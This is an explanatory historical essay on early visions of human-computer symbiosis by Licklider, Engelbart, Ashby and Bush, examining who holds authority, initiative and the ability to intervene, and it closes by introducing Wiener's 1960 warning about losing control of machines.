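# Human-computer symbiosis and the question of who stays in control

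## What were the visions of human-computer partnership?

Human-computer symbiosis is the idea that a person and a computer can work together so closely that the pair thinks better than the person could alone. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took the word from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living in close association. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larva feeds inside the fig. Other researchers of the period described similar partnerships under other names, mainly "intelligence amplification" and "augmentation".

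In all these visions the person leads, picking the problem and deciding when an answer is good enough, while the machine does the laborious work in between. The founders argued for some of this and assumed the rest, which matters when judging whether people still lead.

### Computing around 1960

Most people who used a computer in 1960 did not operate it themselves. In batch processing, they bundled their program and its data into a "job" and gave it to an operator, who ran the waiting jobs one after another (Computer History Wiki, *Batch processing*). The punched-card version was typical of much computing from the 1950s until well into the 1970s, according to the caption of the Computer History Museum's *Cartoon diagram of a typical mainframe job*. A programmer who made one small mistake usually waited several hours for the error message. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains that computers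 were so expensive that it made sense to waste people's time to keep the machine busy.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) put the cost of fast memory at 60 cents to $1.50 per character. At that rate, enough memory for one typed page of 2,000 characters cost $1,200 to $3,000. A display screen that a computer could draw on cost $20,000 to $60,000.

Licklider made fun of the delays in using computers by imagining a general who tries to direct a battle with one. The general formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate. The battle is over by the time he gets the result, a 20-foot sheet of paper full of numbers that only suggest a tactic worth simulating.

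Besides speed, Licklider complained that a programmer had to foresee every turn the calculation might take, because anything unforeseen stopped the whole run. That suited people who already knew exactly what they wanted to ask, but he thought many problems become clear only through trial and error. He wanted people to be able to use the computer while they were still working out the question.

Large computers were too expensive to sit idle while one user thought, so the practical hope was time-sharing, then under development. The machine would switch among many users so fast that each would hardly notice the others. The people around Licklider saw this as a cause as well as a technique. The historian Andrew Russell (2001), in *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969*, quotes Licklider recalling "a kind of little religion" that grew up in his circle around interactive computing.

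### SAGE, where people already worked at screens

The US Air Force paid for one very large exception to batch processing. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, American scientists studied US air defences and found that a low-flying bomber could slip between the widely spaced radars and reach almost any city. The remedy was to place many radars close together and connect them to a computer fast enough to combine their reports while the bombers were still in the air. MIT founded a laboratory to build this system, which became the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE.

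MIT Lincoln Laboratory's published history describes how an interception was supposed to work. Radars detected an approaching formation and sent their data over telephone lines to the nearest direction centre. A computer there turned the data into tracks of individual aircraft. The centre alerted air bases and missile batteries, assigned fighters to targets, and kept sending the fighters updated positions until they met the bombers. The pilots then reported back so the centre could tell whether a second attempt was necessary. The first of these computers began operating on July 1, 1958. At full deployment in 1963, the system had 24 direction centres, each with more than 100 operator stations, and had cost more than the Manhattan Project. By then, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles.

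Each operator sat at a console with a 19-inch screen showing a map of the air situation, which the computer refreshed every two and a half seconds. Operators could ask for more information about an object, and they used a light gun, a pointing device held up to the screen, to give an aircraft its identification number. In *Sage*, a handout for visitors to the centres, Everett, Zraket and Bennington explain that the Air Force still needed all these people because they recognised certain patterns faster than any computer of the day and, above all, because they made the tactical judgments, such as whether an aircraft was hostile and which weapons to commit.

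Instructions flowed both ways between operator and computer. The computer could force an urgent display onto an operator's screen. A second, smaller tube could show him why the computer had rejected something he had tried to do.

Licklider had mixed feelings about systems like SAGE. He cited SAGE as proof that a computer could already suggest a course of action, but in the same paper he complained about large computer-centred control systems in which the human operators mainly do whatever the designers failed to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic" rather than symbiotic, because the people in them were there more to help than to be helped. He does not name SAGE in that passage, but he very likely meant it, since SAGE stands for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. SAGE did prove that a person and a computer could exchange information through a screen within seconds, but it left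 open whether the person was a partner or only filled gaps in the automation.

### The memex and the three founders

The vision of a personal thinking machine predates the computers that could have supported it. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, imagined a desk called the memex in *As We May Think* (1945). It would hold its owner's books, letters and notes on microfilm and project them onto slanted screens at the touch of a key. Its main feature was the "trail", a path through the material that the owner built by permanently joining items, two at a time, with a single keystroke. Bush's example is a man who wonders why the short Turkish bow beat the English longbow in the Crusades. He builds a trail from an encyclopedia through histories to textbooks on elasticity, adds a page of his own analysis, and years later copies the whole trail for a friend.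 The memex stores and retrieves the material, while its owner does all the thinking. Bush held that machines could take over repetitive thought, but that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute".

Three people developed the idea in the computer age. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, supplied the term "intelligence amplifier" for a device that increases the problem-solving power a person can direct. Licklider argued for a close, real-time partnership between people and the new digital computers. Engelbart, at the Stanford Research Institute in California, planned a research programme on "augmenting human intellect", by which he meant raising a person's ability to approach, understand and solve a complex problem. He included language, working methods and training, as well as machines, among the means.

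Engelbart, at least, knew the work of Bush, Ashby and Licklider. His *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness* (1962) asks Bush for permission to quote the memex article at length, and his report that autumn credits Ashby and Licklider.

### Augmentation and automation

In Engelbart's best-known illustration, an architect works at a screen about three feet on a side with a computer called his "clerk". He tries out a building on a steep hillside, and the clerk redraws the excavation and shows the structure from any angle he likes. When he asks about glare, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

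That is augmentation, in which the person still does the task and does it better. In automation, a machine does the task instead. An automated version of the same office would take in the survey data and the client's budget and deliver a finished design. In *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs*, Mark Stefik (2024) similarly distinguishes computers that help people solve problems from artificial intelligence that does things for them.

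The line between augmentation and automation is blurred, because augmenting one person's work can involve automating parts of it. The clerk's glare calculation is fully automated, though a draughtsman might once have done it by hand. Engelbart acknowledged this overlap. He divided all work into processes that happen entirely within the person, processes that a device carries out without human intervention, and composites of the two, and he expected most serious work to be composite. Whether a system augments or automates therefore depends on the task. The clerk may replace the draughtsman while giving the architect a better tool. If the clerk later proposes floor plans as well, the architect's own task shrinks, and there is no obvious point at which he stops being augmented.

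### Three kinds of control

"Who is in control?" is hard to answer partly because "control" covers at least three things. Authority is the power to set goals and make the final decision. Initiative is starting an action without being told to. Intervention is noticing and understanding what a machine is doing, and stopping or correcting it while that still matters.

Authority, initiative and the ability to intervene are separate, so a person can keep one and lose another. Licklider remarked that nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with a detailed specification of the route, because people think in goals and work out the course as they go. Suppose a traveller makes that trip with a navigation app. She has the authority, because she chose Los Angeles and can change her mind whenever she likes. If the app detects a traffic jam and switches her to another highway without being asked, some of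 the initiative has passed to the app. She can still intervene if she sees the change, understands the reason and has time to stay on the old road. If the instruction arrives only as she reaches the exit, or if she has stopped looking at the map, she still has authority over the destination but can't intervene in the change of route.

The computing of 1960 can be divided in the same way. A programmer who submitted a batch job had full authority over it and all of the initiative, since the machine acted only on his instructions. But he could hardly intervene, because the run was over by the time he saw the printout. A SAGE operator could intervene within seconds, but he worked toward goals set by the Air Force, and the computer's program could interrupt him at his console. Interactive computing was meant to let one person set his own goals, use a machine that waited for him, and correct the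 results on the spot.

### Five assumptions

That promise rests on five assumptions about people and machines. These are inferred from the writings of Bush, Licklider and Engelbart, since no founder listed them. The texts support some much better than others.

1. People set the goals. Licklider states this outright, though with the qualification "at least in the early years". Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, describes a system that works at "pursuing the human's goals" and does not discuss any others.

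2. People and machines have different strengths, and the difference lasts. The first half is explicit. Licklider's people are flexible and can reprogram themselves as new information comes in, while his computers are fast, accurate and tied to their instructions. The second half is shakier. A partnership is worth designing only if the difference holds for a good while, but Licklider did not think it would hold forever.

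3. Machines act only when directed. The memex moves when its owner presses a lever, and Engelbart's computer works "in automatic response to human direction". Licklider fits less neatly here. He expected computers to suggest courses of action, and eventually to devise their own procedures for reaching goals that people had stated.

4. People can judge the results in time. Of the five, this one takes the most reading between the lines. Licklider made people the evaluators of whatever the machine contributed, and he relied on them to handle the rare situations that no program covered. Both jobs presuppose someone who can keep up. He did worry about the difference in speed between people and computers, but as a matter of expense, since a costly machine would be wasted on one slow user.

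5. The partnership phase is long. Licklider wrote of a "fairly long interim" before machines would think better alone. Engelbart set no end to it at all: he expected improvements to continue until every discipline that could contribute had come to a standstill.

People keep authority by setting the goals, keep the initiative as long as machines wait for direction, and can intervene only if they can judge in time. All three depend on the assumption that people and machines will remain good at different things. If machines become as good at judging as they are at calculating, there is less reason to have a person evaluate their work, and anyone who does will have a harder time telling whether the results are right.

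## Whom did Licklider expect to lead, and for how long?

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider expected people to lead at first, but he thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo them. He wrote that the time in between might be 10 years or 500. Much of the eight-page paper concerns memory, programming languages and displays, and he discusses leadership in only a handful of sentences, some of them asides.

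### What the partnership was for

Licklider gave the partnership two aims. The first was to bring computers into what he called formulative thinking, when a person is still working out what the problem is and a computer might reveal flaws in the reasoning. The second was to use computers in urgent decisions, particularly those of military commanders. He thought it dangerous to count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision. He expected a corporation president, who has time for briefings, to take up symbiosis only as a hobby.

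The person in charge faces different demands under these aims. A scientist exploring a problem can spend an afternoon checking the computer's output, while a commander with ten minutes to decide needs the computer more and has less time to check it. Licklider left the judging to people in both cases and did not discuss the difference.

Licklider's comparison with the fig tree and its wasp illustrates mutual dependence but doesn't help settle who leads, since neither organism sets goals for the other. The comparison also fits computers only partly, because Licklider explained at length what people would gain from the computer but never what the computer would gain from people, apart from someone to step in when its program couldn't handle a situation.

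### The 85 per cent

Licklider's evidence that people needed such a partner came from observing his own work. He had looked for a time-and-motion study of scientific thinking, like those done on manual work in factories, and found none. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to log what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He soon found that his main activity was keeping records, and he gave up on logging in as much detail as he had planned.

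Licklider reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, which meant finding information, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He needed several hours of calculation to make the figures comparable, and then a few seconds to see the answer.

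Licklider told a similar story in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988). Jerry Elkind, a student he supervised, had plotted his results on about a hundred sheets of graph paper and could not see them all at once. They marked every data point with a heavy blob and spread the sheets over the floor of a university building. The pattern was obvious when they looked down from a mezzanine.

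Licklider's log is thin evidence because he observed only himself and gave no breakdown of the hours. He admitted that the sample was inadequate, and added that he hoped his habits were not typical but feared they were. The 85 per cent figure makes it plausible that a machine could take over a great deal of clerical work, but it cannot show that people have to do the other 15 per cent.

Licklider also noticed from the same log that he chose what to work on, "to an embarrassingly great extent", by how much clerical labour it would take. A computer that made some kinds of work less laborious would therefore change which problems people take up, even if it never proposed a goal of its own.

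### Who does what

In the 1988 interview, Licklider summed up his division of labour as "mainly heuristic versus algorithmic". The person works by judgement and rules of thumb, and the computer does whatever someone can spell out as a complete procedure. The paper describes this division in more detail.

| Function | The person | The computer |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and motivation | Sets the goals and supplies the motivation, "at least in the early years" | No role mentioned |
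| Hypotheses | Formulates them | Turns them into models and tests the models against data |
| Questions and methods | Asks the questions and thinks of procedures | Answers questions, runs simulations and displays the results |
| Criteria | Defines them | No role mentioned |
| Evaluation | Judges the computer's contributions and guides the line of thought | Makes elementary evaluations where the statistics allow |
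| Rare events | Handles them, and fills in where no program applies | No role mentioned |
| Routine work | Says roughly which data to use and approves the selection | Calculates, converts data and plots graphs |
| Diagnosis, pattern matching, judging relevance | Leads, by implication | Does what it profitably can, with a "clearly secondary status" |

Rare events are on the list because there are so many kinds of them. Suppose a system can go wrong in 1,000 unforeseen, independent ways, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on a given day. Each is negligible alone, but at least one will happen on roughly one day in ten. Licklider made this point without numbers, and called handling rare events one of the operator's most important functions in the systems of his day.

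Licklider thought that in many operations the human and computer contributions would blend until nobody could separate them. For example, a person and a computer might both recall relevant precedents, and the computer might then suggest the course of action that the person's intuition favoured. He had gone further in an unpublished manuscript of August 1957, which the historian Kita found among his papers and discusses in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (2003). There he saw "little reason to restrict either the man or the machine" to what at first looked like its own zone, and he suggested that the two would work together more easily if engineers developed the machine partly in man's image.

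Licklider's division of labour therefore depends on what people and computers could do around 1960. He never argues in the paper that people ought to set the goals, for example because they have to live with the results. He writes that they will "of course" set them, but in the same sentence he limits this to the early years. In the paper's opening summary, he writes that people will set the goals but does not mention this limit.

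### Courses and goals

Licklider thought that the gap between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis. Part of the gap was that instructions to a computer specified a course, meaning every step in order, while instructions to a person usually specify a goal. They supply a motive and a criterion for telling when the task is finished, and leave the steps to that person. The traveller from Boston to Los Angeles, for example, cuts down the remaining distance as he goes. Licklider borrowed that description from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who would soon warn that people could lose control of their machines.

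Suppose Licklider could have given his six speech experiments to a computer. If he had specified a course, he would have had to choose a common definition of the speech-to-noise ratio and list every conversion in order. If he had specified only a goal, he could have asked for the six results in comparable form. The program would then have had to choose the definition without his guidance, and that choice might have affected the answer.

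Giving a machine a goal therefore lets it take initiative. The person who states the goal keeps the authority, but the machine starts actions that no one ordered individually. The machine also takes over some of the evaluation, because its program has to check whether it has met the criterion.

Licklider saw two ways of instructing computers by specifying goals. One was to write programs that find their own methods, for instance by hill-climbing (trying small changes and keeping those that improve the result). The other was to let a person string together ready-made routines on the spot, calling each by name. This second method leaves most of the initiative with the person, since each routine runs only when called. Licklider considered it simpler and likely to arrive sooner, and complained that researchers had neglected it.

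Licklider was also confident about self-directed programs, though they had so far been demonstrated only in principle. He called the implications far-reaching but did not spell them out. He expected machines to take over part of the choice of means while people, for the time being, kept choosing the ends.

### Humanly extended machines

Licklider wrote that in older man-machine systems the operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the criterion, and the machine merely extended his arm or his eye. J. D. North of the British company Boulton Paul Aircraft had called this "mechanically extended man". Licklider disliked "semi-automatic" systems, in which people filled the gaps in the automation, and suggested that North might call them "humanly extended machines".

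Licklider almost certainly had the SAGE air defence network in mind, because he made the same complaint about it by name in a November 1958 report to the Air Force. Kita quotes him calling SAGE "too much a matter of men aiding the machine", but adds that it also had people whose job was to think, the commanders and weapons directors. The same network could therefore support a commander's judgement while using other operators to aid the machine.

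This makes Licklider's own list of human duties a little awkward, because it too has people filling gaps when the computer has no suitable routine. His human partner differs from an operator who only fills gaps because the partner also sets the goals and criteria and guides the line of thought. If those duties move to the machine or to a distant headquarters, the person at the console becomes an extension of the machine, even though the equipment hasn't changed. Licklider presents the humanly extended machine as a failed attempt at full automation and does not consider that his symbiosis might also decay into this arrangement.

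Not everyone in Licklider's own design got to lead. The 1957 manuscript proposed a network of computer centres for scientific thinking, in which the partnership was mainly for scientists, engineers and other "thinkers". The other three groups were the maintenance staff, the programmers and the "impedance matchers", who helped the thinkers operate the equipment.

### How long the interim would last

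Licklider estimated that the "fairly long interim" would last 15 years. A study group examining the Air Force's future research problems had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis, which left 15 to use it, but he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. That range would put the end of the partnership between 1975 and 2465.

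Licklider helped make the estimate himself. His November 1958 report, which he presented on behalf of a committee on the roles of men in future Air Force systems, was part of a study by the National Academy of Sciences and the Air Force's research command. According to Kita, he argued in it that machines would reach the same point in 10 to 20 years, or between 1968 and 1978. Kita treats the 1980 figure as the same estimate. The biographical entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* also places him at the Air Force's summer study at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in 1957 and 1958, very likely the same exercise. An Air Force history, *Harnessing the Genie*, counts the Woods Hole meetings among the service's attempts, every ten years or so, to forecast aerospace technology.

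Licklider gave no calculation to support the 1980 date, and round numbers like this are suspect. In *Licklider 1960*, written 64 years later, the AI researcher Karpathy joked that "20 years away" seems to be code for "no idea, long time". He was not sure that machines had reached that point even then.

Licklider's forecast of 10 to 20 years also suited his case for funding symbiosis, since it left enough time for a partnership to be worth paying for. The Air Force paid for much of his work, and by 1961, as Kita describes, symbiosis was competing for its support with artificial intelligence and with bionics, which borrows engineering ideas from living things. Licklider presented symbiosis as the most practical of the three, though he recommended funding artificial intelligence as well. This doesn't prove that he skewed the estimate, but it is a reason not to treat it as neutral.

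The study group also estimated when machines would do "much" problem solving of military significance on their own, but Licklider used its answer to date the end of a period in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. A machine could plan air defence unaided while people still led in physics or law, so the group's threshold is much lower than the one that would end that period. This makes 1980 closer to an earliest date, and Licklider's 500 years looks less like a joke.

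A late start could also have shortened the partnership. Elsewhere in the paper, Licklider imagines that in 10 or 15 years there will be a "thinking center", a computerised library with the symbiotic functions built in. If the partnership had needed such centres to start properly, it would have started between 1970 and 1975, leaving only five to ten years before 1980.

Licklider's concession to machines seems tactical. He introduced it as a way to avoid an argument, saying it seemed worthwhile to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". Kita reads the whole paper as an effort to turn researchers away from full automation, and notes that Licklider had opened his 1958 report by mocking the all-knowing computer. In his sketch, the President presses a golden button, lights flash, and the machine announces that it is glad he asked that question.

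Yet he gave reasons for the concession. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, he wrote, already proved theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. He also mentioned "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", which suggests that he counted himself as one, although Kita takes "other" to mean people other than the researchers he had just cited. He told Aspray and Norberg that he had brought in Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of the field, as consultants at his company. He seems to have believed that machines could overtake people, without having a firm view of when, though he doubted that full automation would arrive soon.

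### A partnership of equals?

Later writers often describe Licklider's proposal as a partnership of equals. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, calls it a "deep, co-equal partnership" in which the computer is a colleague, and contrasts it with Engelbart's view of the computer as a tool. Gupta (2021), in *Modern Machine and Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a general rule that symbiosis must benefit the computer in some way "as an equal part of the relationship".

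Some passages do support that view. The word "symbiosis" describes a relationship between two organisms, not a person's use of a tool. Licklider wanted people and computers to "cooperate in making decisions". Tong's main evidence is the sentence in which Licklider looked forward to thinking with a computer as one thinks "with a colleague whose competence supplements your own".

In context, the sentence is about speed. It follows the example of the general who waits a week for his printout, and in it Licklider concludes that this kind of thinking will require a much tighter coupling between man and machine. Colleagues can answer each other within seconds and still differ in rank. Licklider later compares the computer to "another engineer" across the desk, who would be good for precise drafting, lightning calculation and a perfect memory. Those are the valuable skills of an assistant. He is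 explicit about rank. People, though fallible, make the "leading" contributions and judge what the equipment contributes, while the computer takes second place in diagnosis and pattern recognition. Tong reports most of this division of labour and rightly calls it complementary, but complementary roles need not be equal.

Gupta's version changes the first aim as well. Licklider wanted computers to "facilitate" formulative thinking, which leaves the formulating largely to the person. Gupta requires the computer to be capable of formulative thinking itself, and argues that deep learning comes closest to meeting this requirement. That may be a reasonable standard for a modern system, but it describes a more independent machine than the partner Licklider proposed in 1960, and one closer to the machines he expected to end the interim.

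The best evidence that Licklider expected people and computers to be equals is his remark that their contributions might blend until nobody could tell them apart. Even there, the computer suggests a course of action, which the person can compare with their own judgement. Licklider expected people to lead in the early years and thought machines might lead in the distant future. He described no stage at which the two would be equal, and he did not say who would set the goals if machines took the lead.

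## Where does control sit when a machine amplifies intelligence?

Licklider divided thinking into jobs and gave the leading ones to people. Four years earlier, Ashby (1956) had measured how much a person needs to contribute, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the book's last chapter, which he admitted was somewhat speculative, Ashby argued that people can build machines that solve problems better than their designers could.

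### Ashby's argument

The argument starts with selection, which Ashby measured by how far it cuts down the number of possibilities, counting one bit for each halving. Picking one card out of 52 takes 5.7 bits. A 2-bit selection cuts the pack to 13 cards and another 3 bits leave one or two, so settling on a single card takes another 0.7 bits. It makes no difference what supplies the bits. In one of his examples, a husband rules out every car over £1,000, his wife narrows the rest to two, and they toss a coin to choose between those.

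Ashby then asked what an amplifier does. A crane driver can lift a locomotive by moving a handle, but his effort only works the switches, and coal supplies the power. An engineer would say the crane amplifies nothing, since no more energy comes out than goes in. To the people on the quay, who could not load the ship without it, the amplification is real. Ashby thought both were right. An amplifier draws on a plentiful supply and lets a small input control it.

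Selection works the same way. Suppose a man has to keep a water bath at a steady temperature for a year, correcting it 100 times a day. Each correction is a choice between warmer and cooler, or one bit, so the year takes 36,500 bits. If he builds a thermostat instead, and designing it takes, say, 1,000 bits of decisions, he gets about 36 times as much selection out as he put in.

Ashby extended the argument to intelligence by noticing that solving almost any puzzle means selecting one item from a set, such as the right number of apples in John's sack. A child naming an object in an intelligence test likewise has to pick one word out of all the words there are. If solving problems means selecting appropriately, and selection can be amplified, then so can intelligence. He added that genes already do this. They cannot specify an adult brain in detail, so they build one that learns, and the environment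 supplies the rest.

Krippendorff's short dictionary entry *Intelligence Amplification* uses chess to explain how a machine can outdo its designer. If the programmer lists every good move, the computer can play no better than the programmer. If the programmer instead gives it a way to work out moves and remember which ones succeeded, it may come to choose better moves than the programmer can. Krippendorff describes Ashby's amplifier as having one part that generates options and another that tests them against a criterion from outside. The amplifier stops when an option passes, and the designer need not know all the options.

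Trying options one by one would be hopeless for large problems, but it is often possible to rule out many at once. Ashby imagined looking for one particular atom among all those in the visible universe, about 10<sup>73</sup> by his count. Someone who could ask once a second which half of the remaining atoms included it would find it in just over four minutes. This works only if one question can rule out a whole group, which is easiest when a problem splits into parts that hardly affect each other.

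The argument is weakest where it moves from selection to intelligence. Ashby wrote only that it was "not impossible" that the two were equivalent. Puzzles make the idea look better than it is because each comes with a set of possible answers and a test for the right one, while Licklider's formulative thinking takes place before there are answers to choose from or a test to apply.

In *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby points out that people and computers can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. An amplifier that selects better than its designer must therefore get information from another source, and that source helps determine the result.

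### A selection of 20 bits

Suppose an architect has a program that offers twenty places for a window in a building. Each place either has a window or doesn't, so there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible buildings, and picking one is a selection of 20 bits. To save on heating, the architect asks for the building that loses the least heat. Checking one design a minute, day and night, would take him two years. The program checks a thousand a second, so it finishes in less than 18 minutes and returns a building with no windows.

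The architect forgot to mention daylight, which would hardly have mattered if he had worked by hand. Suppose he had sketched eight designs at random and kept the one that lost the least heat, which is 3 bits of selection. If all windows lose the same amount of heat, that design would have about seven windows on average, and the building would be slightly dark. With 20 bits of selection, the same criterion gives him a building with no windows, because the machine also amplifies the error in the criterion.

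The architect controlled which building was selected only through the criterion. The firm that wrote the program had some control too, because it decided where windows could go and how to calculate heat loss. Ashby gives a similar case of a man who protects his equipment from an unsteady electricity supply by choosing one of three stabilisers in a catalogue. His choice supplies only 1.6 bits of selection, and Ashby calls his dependence on the manufacturer blatant.

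The architect still has authority and can intervene. He sees at once that the windows are missing, adds daylight to the criterion and runs the program again. But he can correct the fault only because he can see it. If the program had chosen among kinds of insulation, and the winner tended to rot after ten years, he would not have found the fault by looking at the design.

### Whose criterion?

The criterion has to come from outside the part of the machine that does the selecting, but it does not have to come from a person. Choosing a criterion is itself a selection, so by Ashby's reasoning a machine could amplify that choice too.

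He saw no problem with long chains of control. Twenty men who cannot keep two thousand rooms at the right temperature by hand might manage it by maintaining air conditioners. A doctor who keeps the men healthy could then claim to regulate the rooms too, one step further back. The doctor does have some influence on the temperature, but it is too indirect to help someone who feels cold.

Ashby also hoped for a regulator "of much more than human capacity" that would deal with the ills of society, and he asked whether people could use their present abilities to build one. He mentioned sociologists as possible builders, but he did not discuss how they would choose its goals or who could overrule them. The people who set the criterion would have to live under the machine's decisions, and a mistake like the architect's might be much harder to reverse.

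### Engelbart's trained person

Engelbart began his 1962 report with the person. People are rarely able to deal with a complex situation directly, he argued, and rely on four kinds of help:

- artifacts, meaning physical objects from pencils to computers
- language, meaning the concepts a person divides the world into and the symbols for them
- methodology, meaning procedures and strategies
- training, which makes the person good at using the other three

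Douglas Engelbart called the combination the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. To show how much the artifacts matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. The writing was slower, larger and less precise, and it tired his hand. He thought that a civilisation with no better writing tool would have kept different records and developed different ideas.

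All work in this system breaks down into smaller processes. Writing a memo, for example, involves planning it, developing the content, composing the text, producing copies and distributing them. Something has to call on these processes in the right order and at the right time. Engelbart called this the "executive capability" and said it consists of planning, selecting and supervising. It may rest on strategy and learned method, but also on habit and prejudice.

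The architect with the computer "clerk" does nearly all the executive work himself, deciding when to move on from the excavation to the walls and then to the interior. The clerk keeps his working lists and brings them up when he asks. Near the end, and only because he orders it, the clerk does the complicated job of combining the daily movements of everyone who will use the building and marking where traffic will be heavy.

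Engelbart listed many roles for the person, including goal setter, supervisor, clerk, janitor and proprietor "(or at least a major stockholder)" of the system. He did not explain the qualification, which may be a joke, but a major stockholder can be outvoted and so may not have full control.

### Why he accepted "intelligence amplifier"

During the study, people joked several times that Engelbart was looking for an "intelligence amplifier", Ashby's term. He rejected the term at first because he did not expect to make anyone more intelligent, only to match people's existing intelligence more closely to their problems.

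He changed his mind after asking where the intelligence of a sophisticated computer system comes from. He traced it from the program down to the machine's basic commands, then to circuits and transistors, and didn't find it at any level. He concluded that it came from how the parts were organised, which let them do more together than they could separately. He thought the same was true of nerve cells in the brain. By that reasoning, a person and a well-organised set of tools and methods together form a system more intelligent than the person alone, though the person's native intelligence stays the same.

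Engelbart attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole H-LAM/T system, with language, artifacts, methods and training as the amplifier. This complicates the question of control. The architect in his example holds the authority, but without the computer "clerk" he is no more intelligent than he was before. He may be unable to check by himself a design that he could only produce with the clerk's help, and then has to use part of the system to check the rest.

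### Does the executive have to be human?

The definition of executive capability describes a function that a person need not perform, and Engelbart allowed artifacts to carry out processes on their own. He also regarded executive work as a burden. He compared it to layers of contractors who plan, subcontract and supervise while workers at the bottom do the actual job. He wrote that if the workers somehow knew what to do and when, nobody would notice that the contractors had gone. He expected significant gains even if a computer only made the executive processes more effective, because people could then spend more time on the work itself. This nearly reverses the usual picture, in which the machine works and the person supervises.

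In one scene of the report, Joe, a fictional user who demonstrates the system, starts a process during which he says the computer is "in the executive seat". He wants a name and a definition for a new category. The computer asks him a series of questions, choosing each according to his earlier answers. After a little over a minute, it displays two suggested names, a memory aid, a list of similar categories and a definition.

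Joe still has authority, since he started the process and can take the definition apart afterwards, but the computer has the initiative while the process runs. Joe also doesn't have to remember the rules of the analysis. Elsewhere he compares the computer to a helper who runs long routines and stops at any step that needs a wider view. The helper hands over enough information for that step, then carries on, and neither needs to understand the whole routine. This is uncomfortably close to the arrangement Licklider disliked, in which people fill the gaps in the automation.

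In *Synthetic Expertise*, Fulbright and Walters (2022) write that nobody envisioned Engelbart's artifacts doing any high-level thinking. That is fair for most of Engelbart's report, in which he calls the computer much less intelligent than any human helper Joe's group would hire, but it overlooks the executive role. They also write that Ashby left all the thinking to the human, which is hard to reconcile with a machine that does most of the selecting.

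They propose to measure augmentation by dividing the machine's share of the cognitive work by the person's. If the machine does 30 units and the person 10, the "augmentation factor" is 3. At their highest level the person does no cognitive work, and they accept that the term "augmentation" then makes no sense. The ratio is a reasonable measure of who does the work, but it doesn't measure authority. The architect who asked for the least heat loss did almost none of the work, but he alone set the goal.

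Other parts of Engelbart's framework tie control to people. He wrote that the system's processes are "subject to human motivation, purpose, and will". He wanted the system to produce comprehension in the person as well as solutions, and he assumed that the key decision on a complex problem would come from the person's own understanding. A machine that did all the planning, selecting and supervising could deliver solutions its user didn't understand, which would fall well short of what he meant by augmentation.

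Engelbart's framework needs a person who has purposes and understands the problem, but that person need not be the executive. Engelbart included this requirement in his statement of the system's purpose but described no mechanism to enforce it. He may not have meant the framework to support this conclusion, since he asked readers of the 1963 version to treat it as tentative.

### Using each gain to pursue the next

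Engelbart planned to seek the quickest gains first and use them to pursue the next ones. He wanted to start with computer programmers, partly because it is easy to test whether a program works and partly because his own researchers had to write programs. A group of four to six people would build tools to improve their own programming, then use those tools to build better ones. He had once favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects. By 1962 he thought that real gains would be obvious, and that the group should take a more scientific approach only if it saw no gains after a year or so.

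Gains of this kind compound. Suppose each round of tools makes the group 20 per cent faster, and the first round takes 12 months. The second then takes 10 months and the third a little over 8. Five rounds take about 43 months instead of 60, and by the end the group works about two and a half times as fast as at the start. These figures are only an illustration. The nearest thing to an estimate in the report comes from Joe, a fictional character, who says that three people using the system together are perhaps ten times as effective as three without it.

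The group decides whether a tool has helped and what to build next, so people keep authority. Engelbart did not think they would need a carefully worded criterion to recognise an improvement. That seems optimistic given Ashby's argument, because errors in judging improvement would also compound. For example, a group that valued speed and overlooked reliability would write failing programs faster each round.

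Engelbart also thought the computer might do some of the improving, for instance through programs that make fairly sophisticated changes to other programs. People's share of the work could then shrink with each round, and he set no limit on how far.

### Three views of authority

Ashby, Engelbart and Licklider all let a person set the goal, but for different reasons. Licklider based this on what people and computers could do around 1960. Engelbart made serving human purposes part of the system's aim, so a machine that pursued its own goals would no longer be augmenting anyone. Ashby's argument requires only a criterion and works equally well whoever supplies it.

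They differ more over what the person does after setting the goal. With Ashby's amplifier, a person who has stated the criterion is no longer needed. Licklider's person stays to judge the results and guide the line of thought. Engelbart's person is the most involved, working with the computer minute by minute and sometimes answering its questions. An architect who worked that way would have noticed the windows disappearing long before they were all gone. But he could not have searched through all the designs, because looking at each one for a second would have taken twelve days without a break.

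## Who warned in the 1960s that control could be lost, and what was the reply?

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* that machines could escape their makers' control. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) appeared two months after Licklider's paper but was not a reply to it, because Wiener had adapted his article from a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959. Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program was probably Wiener's main example, replied in *Science* in September 1960.

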